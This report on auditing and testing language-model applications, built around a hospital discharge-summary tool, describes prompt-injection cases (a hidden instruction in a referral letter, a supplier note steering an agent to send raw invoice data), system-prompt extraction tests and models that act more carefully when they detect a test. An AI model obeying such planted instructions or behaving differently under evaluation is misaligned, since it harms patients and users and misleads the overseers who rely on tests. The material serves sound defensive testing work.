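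A further difficulty is that a model audit takes place before developers adapt the model, and adaptation can make it more capable as well as less safe. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied, such as teaching a model to use tools, improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An audit of the original model may therefore cover a noticeably weaker system than the one customers use. Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for providers are necessary but may not be enough, and that some developers may need duties of their own. They also note that confirmed cases of harm from developers' modifications are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

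Those who favour examining the model and those who favour examining the application are partly looking for different harms. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineers, who assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, with researchers who ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Where auditors should put more effort therefore depends on the harm. Bomb-making instructions are better investigated at the model provider than at a hospital that uses the model, but most everyday product failures, such as medication missing from a discharge summary, are better investigated in the application.

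### The components in between

Neumann and Singh argue that both camps examine the ends of the chain and miss what happens between them. Other researchers study system prompts, retrieval or tools, but usually one at a time. A doctor may not know that her question passes through a privacy filter, a program that standardises medical terms and a database before it reaches the model. Neumann and Singh call for methods that track how information changes at each step, but their paper is a research agenda and does not supply one.

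The retrieval fault described above is this kind of case, but finding it does not require a fourth audit. The three-part scheme needs deeper application audits more than it needs another level. Mökander and colleagues say that application auditors can usually manage with inputs and outputs, but auditors who see only those cannot explain the omission. If they could also read the exact text that the tool sent to the model, they could check in minutes whether it included the plan to restart the blood thinner.

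A newer framework puts such records at its centre. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory documents to find out who has to answer for a language-model application when it causes harm. They arrange the answers in four layers, each with a named party and a set of records:

- **Provenance:** the model provider, and anyone who fine-tunes the model, document what the model is and how they trained it.
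- **Application logic:** the developer and the deploying organisation record the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and the system's uncertainty for each output.
- **Human oversight:** the deploying organisation and the professional who reviews the output record what she changed and why.
- **Governance and redress:** the deploying organisation assigns responsibilities, investigates incidents and compensates or otherwise helps people who were harmed.

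In the paper's worked example about blood thinners, a clinician asks for a summary of a patient's options. The documentation specifies which version of the model is in use. The application retrieves guidelines, cites a source for each statement and declines to answer when its confidence is low. The clinician strikes out an unsupported sentence and records her reason. When auditors later find that the application keeps declining the same kind of question, the hospital has the configuration changed.

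The list of retrieved documents would expose a missing instruction, but citations would not, because there is no sentence to attach them to. Chaturvedi and colleagues class keeping this kind of record for each output as an emerging practice with no standard format.

In the 2023 scheme by Mökander and colleagues, governance audits concern the model provider, whereas in this framework the top layer, governance, belongs to the hospital. This draws attention to the boundary between the provenance and application layers, where Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down. A hospital can order its own staff to change how they review drafts, but it has no authority over the model provider. It can only choose another model, negotiate its contract or rely on the law.

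They present the framework as a synthesis of the literature and have not tested it in use. They rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality. They also found that legal duties are most detailed for human oversight and monitoring after release, where there is the least evidence about what works.

### Do the exemptions survive agents?

To keep auditing practical, Mökander and colleagues left application developers out of governance audits and proposed auditing only some applications. They thought governance audits of developers would be hard to carry out because so many scattered companies build applications. Governance and model audits would be compulsory for every model provider. They gave no general rule for choosing which applications to audit, but they suggested adding audits of medical devices to existing approval procedures.

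Both concessions were easier to defend when most applications produced text for somebody to read. Developers now build agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, such as sending messages or changing files. If the discharge tool also sent the medication list to the patient's pharmacy, and the list left out the blood thinner, the pharmacy might pack the wrong medicines before a doctor read the draft. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework fails for agents because it assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. They suggest that agents would need advance permission, limits on their actions, and a way to interrupt and reverse those actions.

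The developer's own work also matters more in an agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that an automated scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them classed as critical. Only 134 of the findings had the highest confidence rating, several of the projects are research prototypes, and a scanner flags suspicious code without proving that an attacker could exploit it. Still, these weaknesses are in the software around the model, which an audit of the provider or the model would not cover.

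Developers often publish little about the safety of commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents. The researchers found nothing for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. A company may have run tests without publishing them, but when the researchers invited all the developers to correct their entries, only four made substantive comments. Nearly all the agents used GPT, Claude or Gemini models. That is a good reason to audit the model providers thoroughly, but the agents need auditing too, because products that share a model can have very different tools and permissions.

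The exemption of all developers from governance audits now looks too broad. There are too many developers to audit every one, but the largest are easy to identify. Most US hospitals that draft discharge summaries with AI get the tool from their record supplier, so auditing one large supplier could benefit many hospitals. Auditors could ask who approves changes to the retrieval software, whether anyone reads the model provider's list of weaknesses, and what happens to hospitals' complaints. Williams and colleagues favour similar targeting. They would place duties only on developers who could still raise risks to an unacceptable level after providers have taken precautions. They count building an agent around a model as a modification, so these duties could apply to agent developers.

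Auditing only some applications still makes sense, because a tool that suggests slide titles does not need as much scrutiny as one that summarises medical records. High stakes are one reason to audit an application, and agents add another when their actions take effect before anyone can check them. A discharge tool that contacts pharmacies meets both conditions and should have an application audit before release, including a test of whether staff can stop or reverse its actions.

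## How is an application tested before it goes live?

Before release, a team can run an application on prepared cases and check what it produces. One of the most detailed public procedures for this is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The procedure starts once the application is complete, with its system prompt, filters and other components in place. The team chooses the relevant risks and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the application's outputs, tests its components, and decides whether to release it or repair it and test again.

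### Choosing the risks and the pass marks

The Starter Kit covers five common risks: inaccurate or invented content, bias in decisions, undesirable content such as hate speech, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that override the application's safeguards. Few products need equal effort on all five. IMDA gives the example of a chatbot that summarises medical histories for hospital staff and advises them on how urgently patients need care. Its summaries might omit or invent conditions, and its advice might systematically recommend less care for some groups. Leaks and hostile prompts could matter less because only staff use the chatbot, but IMDA still recommends a small test for risks that seem minor. Such a test would be wise for the discharge tool, because if it reads letters from outside the hospital, an instruction hidden in one of them could reach the model even if only staff use the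 tool.

Some features of a product make failures more likely, such as fine-tuning, which can weaken the model's safeguards. Failures are also more likely when there is too much text for staff to review carefully, as could easily happen on a busy ward.

The team sets its pass marks before testing so that it isn't tempted to lower them after a disappointing result. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because the harm an error can do depends on the product. For example, an invented detail does little harm in a poem, but in medical advice it could injure a patient.

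Some pass marks are absolute. For illegal content, IMDA recommends accepting no failures on the test set, however well the application does elsewhere. Where no absolute standard exists, the team can compare the application with a person doing the same work, a rival product, the underlying model or the previous version. For a discharge tool, the natural comparison is with summaries that physicians write, which the Groningen researchers used. But a tool could match physicians on average and still make mistakes that nobody expects from a physician.

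Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 test prompts. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, so it could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. A single failure in a high-stakes category, such as harmful specialist advice, therefore requires investigation whatever the overall score.

When each organisation sets its own pass marks, two products can both pass after meeting quite different standards. A hospital told that a tool has passed should therefore ask what the pass mark was and who chose it.

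### One test for each risk

The table applies the Starter Kit's five risks to the discharge tool.

| Risk | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare each draft with a summary that a specialist wrote from the full notes | The draft invents a fact or omits a necessary one |
| Bias in decision making | Change only the patient's sex in the record and compare the recommended follow-up | The recommendation changes for no medical reason |
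| Undesirable content | Use records that describe assaults, overdoses and abuse | The draft uses demeaning language, or a filter blocks a legitimate summary |
| Data leakage | Put an unusual invented name in one patient's record, then request other patients' summaries | The name appears in another patient's draft |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Hide an instruction to omit all medicines in a referral letter | The draft follows the instruction |

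To measure accuracy, IMDA suggests splitting long outputs into separate claims and calculating their precision and completeness. Precision is the share of claims in the output that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims in the output divided by the number of claims in a specialist's summary. If an output contains 20 claims, 19 of them accurate, and the specialist's summary contains 25, precision is 95% and completeness is 76%.

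The team needs both figures because a draft can have perfect precision and still omit the plan to restart the blood thinner. Copying out the entire record would give perfect completeness, so IMDA also suggests measuring length. Neither figure reflects how much a claim matters. Omitting the blood thinner lowers completeness by four percentage points, the same as omitting the name of the ward. A hospital could therefore set a separate, absolute pass mark for medication changes.

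The Starter Kit also describes a real bias test. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells a tool that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. Asenion, a testing firm, invented candidates who gave identical answers but differed in race and gender. It then applied the four-fifths rule from US employment practice. Under this rule, a group's success rate may indicate bias if it is less than 80% of the reference group's rate. If 50% of the reference group succeeds, for instance, a rate below 40% for another group calls for investigation.

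IMDA recommends supplementing a fixed set of test cases with red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses and adapt to what they find. Prism Eval, another testing firm, automated red teaming for a customer chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. Its software wrote a hostile prompt, a model judge scored the chatbot's reply, and the software used the score to write a better attack.

### Testing the whole product, then its parts

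Output testing checks only what the application produces. Component testing examines a single part of the application, either by running it on its own or by switching it off to see what changes. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the AI testing company Resaro, describes how Singapore Airlines used both methods on a search assistant for its public website. IMDA was a partner in the exercise.

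The assistant searches the airline's databases by keyword and by meaning, and a language model writes an answer from the documents it finds. The airline and Resaro considered five types of risk and focused on inaccurate or incomplete answers, because wrong advice about travel requirements could cause financial losses and the airline had already added safeguards against the other risks.

The test set had 2,800 questions, each with a reference answer. Resaro's language-model software generated about two-thirds of them. The rest were questions from the airline's own tests, altered with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.

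Resaro began with the finished answers. A language model split each answer and its reference into claims, such as "a visa is required for entry". A model judge then measured precision, the share of the answer's claims that the reference supported, and completeness, the share of the reference's claims that the answer contained. Resaro combined the two into an F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × completeness / (precision + completeness). The discharge draft with 95% precision and 76% completeness would score 0.84.

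An F1 score does not show which component caused a fault, so Resaro took three more measurements:

- Retrieval recall is the share of the necessary documents that the search found.
- Retrieval precision is the share of the documents found that were relevant.
- Faithfulness is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved documents support.

In the discharge tool, these measurements would help explain the missing blood thinner. Low retrieval recall would suggest the software never fetched the note containing the plan. If it did fetch the note, the model probably left out the instruction while writing.

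Component tests can also reveal faults even when the application's output is correct. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes a tool at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that reads reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples. The tool extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. SoftServe, a consulting company, tested it on about 100 past reports for which specialists had supplied the correct facts and recommendations.

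Sometimes the tool recommended the right follow-up even though it had extracted a fact incorrectly. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so one error does not always change the result. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors, and the same misreading could produce the wrong recommendation for another patient. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time, which is modest for a hospital, but it covered only one narrow task.

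The last step is to compare the results with the pass marks and decide whether the application can go live. This decision also depends on the product's purpose. IMDA notes that precision may matter more than completeness in a question-answering application, because a user who gets a partial answer can ask another question. A discharge summary has a greater need to be complete, because a family doctor who reads it weeks later may not know that there is anything to ask.

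### What happened when companies tried it

IMDA drew partly on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it launched in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. According to the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the Pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be live or intended for release, and the testers had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed them. Twelve of the applications served internal users and five served external users. The Foundation counted 15 that summarised text and 13 that used retrieval, so many had the same basic parts as a discharge tool.

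The deployers were most interested in three risks: poor accuracy or robustness, breaches of the rules for their particular use, and unsafe content. Testers rarely used public benchmarks except to check the content safety of applications used by people outside the organization. Most needed test cases that matched the product. One lesson from testing a health assistant was that fixed or universal test sets do not capture how varied real applications are (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). For example, a benchmark of medical exam questions contains none of a hospital's abbreviations or note types. Content safety is probably an exception because threats and hate speech look much the same in many products.

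The Pilot ended with four recommendations:

- Test the risks that matter in the product's own setting.
- Expect to create test data, including realistic, hostile and unusual cases, because no suitable set will be ready.
- Test inside the application as well as its outputs, especially if it is an agent.
- Use model judges, but design them carefully and check them against people.

These recommendations come from practitioners' experience, and outsiders have little means of checking them. SoftServe and the hospital kept their scores confidential, and Resaro published its method for the airline without the results. In the Pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, participants also publish their methods and lessons but can keep the test results private, and taking part does not certify a product (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2025). Outsiders therefore cannot tell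 how many faults the tests found or missed.

By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Some of the newer case studies give findings in general terms. In AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, the testing firm Knovel Engineering examined a chatbot that plays a patient so medical students in Singapore can practise interviews. To test for leaks, the testers claimed to be quality-assurance staff and asked the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. They also told it the simulation was over, to see whether it would stop acting as the patient.

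The program's resistance to such attacks improved after repairs, but updates made its handling of English and Chinese less stable. A team that reran only the attacks would have missed this, which is a good reason to repeat all the tests after any repair. The testers also asked 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices and found that tone did not affect the program's behaviour, which is a weakness in a product for teaching empathy. A general benchmark would be unlikely to test for it.

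The reference answers can themselves be wrong. Resaro also tested LawNet AI, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* warns that newer court decisions can supersede older ones and that a small change in a question can change the correct answer. General-purpose software for generating test questions does not account for either problem. A hospital would have a similar problem if its reference summary listed a medicine that was stopped in a later note.

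AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* reports that participants in the Pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Singapore has since proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the proposed standard builds on the Starter Kit. A standard of this kind could make results easier to compare without setting one pass mark for every product.

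### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the discharge tool omits a medication change in a fraction *p* of its drafts. If the drafts are independent, the chance that *n* drafts contain no such omission is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because with any higher rate, *n* clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

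| Clean tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that the rate is below 1%, a team therefore needs 299 clean tests. If its plan allows for one failure, it needs 473 tests. As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Test sets of that size are useful for finding common faults, but they cannot show that a serious fault is rare. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year could run 100 clean tests and still expect up to about 600 bad summaries a year.

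Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's figure of roughly 10,000 is too low, because that many prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the product will handle. Hand-picked or synthetic cases can expose faults, but the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent as well. Ten misspelled versions of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten different questions. The airline's 2,800 questions included many such variants, and treating them all as independent would make the bound look tighter than it is. Similarly, drafting one patient's summary ten times shows how much the drafts vary but reveals little about other patients.

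### When a model grades the answers

Checking 299 summaries against the full notes would take a clinician about 100 hours, at 20 minutes each. Testers therefore often use a model judge, a language model instructed to grade another system's outputs. Model judges and human review were the two most popular ways of grading in the Pilot.

Judges make mistakes of two kinds, and a team can measure both by having experts grade a sample of the same outputs. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. The outputs it flags are a mixture of real faults and false alarms, so the flagged rate is usually different from the true failure rate. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they correct for it with this formula:

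true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of summaries as faulty. The true rate of faulty summaries is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. In a batch of 1,000 summaries, 40 are faulty, and the judge flags 32 of them and misses eight. It also flags 48 of the 960 good summaries, so 48 of its 80 flags are false alarms. The uncorrected figure of 8% is twice the true rate.

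The corrected failure rate is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the judge passed 95 of 100 summaries that experts had graded as good, its real specificity could plausibly be between 0.89 and 0.98. The true failure rate could then be between zero and about 8%, even if the other figures were exact. With 1,000 good summaries and the same pass rate, the range for the failure rate narrows to between 2% and about 5.5%. A small check by experts can identify a very poor judge, but it is not enough to estimate the failure rate precisely.

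A judge that misses faults also weakens the evidence from a clean run. If the judge detects 80% of faults and never raises a false alarm, a team needs 373 clean results instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the expert-graded sample and on the outputs it grades later, which a recent experiment gives reason to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models judge whether restaurant recommendations met a user's criteria, such as price and good service. Each recommendation either met all the criteria or broke exactly one, in which case the judge could see a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers varied the account of the work that came with each recommendation, from none to a detailed list of steps that claimed to verify every criterion. After excluding a few unreadable responses,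 they had 4,551 judgments.

The judges caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was, but the accounts made them reject more good recommendations. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the detailed one. The increase varied widely between models. With the most elaborate account, the rate rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6. Naming the restaurant beside each review lowered Qwen3-Next's rate to 65%.

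A change of this size would make the corrected failure rate badly wrong. Suppose a team measured a judge's accuracy on recommendations without accounts, then used that measurement to correct the judge's results on recommendations with detailed accounts. At the average rates in the experiment, a true failure rate of 4% would appear as about 38% after correction. The team also couldn't rely on the judge's stated confidence to find the mistakes. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

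The experiment used only 19 tasks, all about restaurants, and the judge could see the proof of each error. The near-perfect detection therefore may not carry over to discharge summaries, where a judge has to detect that one line from a long record is missing. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which an answer's position or length influenced judges, and in which judges preferred their own outputs. A judge may also miss the application's errors if both use the same model.

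For some checks, a team can use ordinary code instead of a model judge. SoftServe wrote code to compare the extracted facts with the specialists' answers and to apply the follow-up guidelines. Such code gives the same result every time, though a programmer can forget an unusual case, as happened a few times at SoftServe. A hospital could similarly use code to check whether every medicine on the discharge list appears in the draft, leaving clinicians more time for the parts that need judgement.

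### What a pass cannot show

Some models now recognise tests. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its pass rate will overstate how well it behaves in real use, and running more tests of the same kind will not remove the error. Obviously artificial prompts, such as an announcement that a simulation is over, are probably the easiest to recognise. Testers can make detection harder by sending realistic records through the product's normal route, although they cannot be certain that the model did not detect the test. Detection is a greater concern in tests for deliberate misbehaviour than in tests for omissions that happen because the software never fetched a note.

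Testing drafts also leaves out the people who use the drafts. IMDA suggests pilots with early users before full release. The Oxford trial described earlier strongly supports this, since tests with simulated patients did not reliably predict how real people would do. For the discharge tool, a pilot could compare the summaries that doctors sign with the full notes to see whether the doctors' corrections remove the tool's mistakes or add new ones.

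Even a good pilot tests the application only with the version, staff and patients of that period. If the supplier later changes the model, the hospital has to test again. Only monitoring after release will reveal gradual changes in the hospital's patients or records.

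## Can human reviewers catch an application's mistakes?

Once the discharge tool is in use, the doctor who reads each draft before signing it is the patient's last protection. A hospital may accept a tool that sometimes omits a medicine because it expects her to notice. In experiments, reviewers catch some mistakes but miss many others, often while confident that they have checked properly.

### What a reviewer needs

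A reviewer needs time, the power to intervene and, as Gaube and colleagues point out, enough understanding to recognise a problem. The doctor understands the medicine, but she may not know that the retrieval software skips a type of note.

Even a skilled doctor with plenty of time needs evidence to tell that the draft is wrong. A wrong dose contradicts the drug chart, but a draft that leaves out the plan to restart the blood thinner still reads well. She will notice the omission only if she remembers the plan or opens the original note.

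Some errors are much easier to see than others. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably close to the best case for human review, because a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical and the clinician who dictated it may remember what she said. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

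### Review as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, and it can also be used to measure a reviewer's performance. Drafts with errors look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some good drafts look more suspicious than some bad ones. She flags a draft when her suspicion passes a level called her decision threshold.

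Her sensitivity is how well she can tell bad drafts from good ones, wherever she sets the threshold. (For model judges, the word meant the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags. In signal detection, that share is the hit rate.) The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of good drafts she flags, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero.

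Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 drafts, of which 5% contain a serious error. She catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the good drafts, so her d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The table compares her results with those she would get if her hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same but a better tool made serious errors in only 0.5% of drafts.

| | 5% of drafts contain a serious error | 0.5% of drafts contain one |
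|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 2 |
| Good drafts wrongly flagged | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | about 3% |

Telling the reviewer to be more careful may only lower her threshold for flagging a draft. To catch 90% of the errors with the same sensitivity, she would have to flag 40% of the good drafts, which is 380 false alarms instead of 95. Each false alarm takes time to resolve, and she may change a sentence that was right. To catch more errors without more false alarms, she needs higher sensitivity, which could come from better evidence, more time or more training.

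### Why better systems can be harder to supervise

The better tool is safer, since two errors get through instead of 20. But the reviewer's job becomes less rewarding, because about 97 of every 100 drafts she flags turn out to be fine. A doctor who signs ten summaries a week would come across a serious error about once every 20 weeks, compared with once every two weeks before.

She would also have a good reason to become less suspicious. According to the theory, an ideal reviewer flags a draft when what she sees is more likely to come from a bad draft than from a good one by at least this factor:

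(good drafts ÷ bad drafts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

The first tool produces 19 good drafts for every bad one, and the better tool produces 199. A reviewer who catches 60% of the first tool's errors and flags 10% of its good drafts is acting as if a missed error is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. If she keeps that weighting with the better tool, and her ability to tell good drafts from bad ones doesn't change, she should flag only about three drafts in 1,000 and would catch about 10% of the errors.

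Real reviewers are not ideal, and most doctors would presumably consider a serious error more than nine times worse than a false alarm. Still, the calculation shows that a reviewer's hit rate can fall sharply even if her skill and effort stay the same. A hospital that wants her to keep catching 60% of errors has to accept about 100 false alarms for every three errors she finds, and give her time to deal with them.

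Reviewers' attention and practice also suffer when an application does the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need when the automation fails. A doctor who trained with the tool may not have written enough discharge summaries to know what tends to go missing.

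The better tool remains preferable. The risk is that a hospital uses it for ten times as many patients, or drops another check such as a pharmacist's, because it assumes reviewers still catch most of the errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent information. It can lead a reviewer to accept an error in the system's output or overlook a problem that the output leaves out. The missing blood thinner could easily lead to the second kind of mistake. A doctor who writes a summary from scratch has to go through the notes, while a doctor who starts with a finished draft can easily think only about the subjects it covers.

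In signal detection terms, the bias can work in two ways. If the doctor reads the notes but gives the draft the benefit of the doubt, her threshold for flagging an error is too high, and a warning or different incentives might help. If she never opens the notes, her sensitivity is low, and making her more suspicious will mostly produce more false alarms. Experiments suggest that low sensitivity is a large part of the problem.

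### Doctors who review drafted messages

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies.

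On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, so one unusually difficult case or a few careless people don't explain the result. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The patients were fictional, so the physicians may have been less careful than they would be with their own patients. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and rarer errors should be harder to catch. The summary does not include how often physicians made a correct draft worse, so their sensitivity cannot be calculated.

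*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that almost all such drafts in real-world pilots needed editing before clinicians sent them, that few clinicians used the drafting function, and that time savings were inconsistent. Researchers commonly measured how much text clinicians had changed, which is a poor measure of safety because a doctor can rewrite half a message to sound warmer and leave a dangerous sentence unchanged.

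Careful review can also use up the time the tool was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing an AI response than writing one themselves. A hospital that bought the tool to save time may then be reluctant to give doctors enough time for a proper check.

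### People who oversee a coding agent

The physicians' simulation shows that reviewers miss errors, but it does not show at which step their checks go wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded each step of the review in an experiment with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the Python programming language. Each participant completed six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed those checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

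Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The table shows how much progress they made.

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
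| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

Almost all participants checked something, but the most common failure was choosing a check that might not expose the defect. These participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise the defect.

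A doctor who reads a draft for style and good sense is making a general check. Comparing the draft with the medicines the patient was taking on admission is a targeted check, and it would reveal the missing blood thinner. A hospital that only tells staff to "review the draft" leaves each doctor to work out which checks matter.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more defects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair, so longer reviews do not necessarily catch more defects.

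Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of them were relevant. This is encouraging for hospitals because feedback is cheap, but practice may explain some of the gain.

An obvious failure also seemed to make participants more attentive, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

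The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The gap between confidence and success matters more for oversight, because it means a hospital cannot rely on its doctors' own assessments of how well they are checking.

### Approving an agent's actions

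Agents often ask a person to approve a consequential action before taking it, but a single request may look harmless even when the action would complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

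The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half about legitimate requests and half about unsafe ones. They varied the approval screen, and 20 people saw each version.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
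| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the ordinary short prompt, people approved 73% of all requests and more than half of the unsafe ones. Better screens made people stricter and also helped them distinguish unsafe requests from legitimate ones. If refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a legitimate one as a false alarm, the group's d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short prompt to 1.8 with the consequence screen. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information was uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

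The participants were unpaid volunteers judging invented tasks, so the figures do not show how often people approve agents' requests at work. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row has much less reason to study the next one, and could well approve a larger share of the unsafe ones.

### Does oversight add safety or only shift blame?

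In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms, though the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Requiring oversight therefore makes a faulty tool look acceptable without fixing it, and lets the vendor and the agency avoid responsibility because a person approved the decision.

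The argument applies to the discharge tool. Suppose the patient has a stroke because nobody restarted his blood thinner. The supplier can say that its tool only writes drafts, and the hospital can point to its rule that doctors must check them. The doctor signed the summary, but she had only a few minutes to check a fluent draft and could not change the software.

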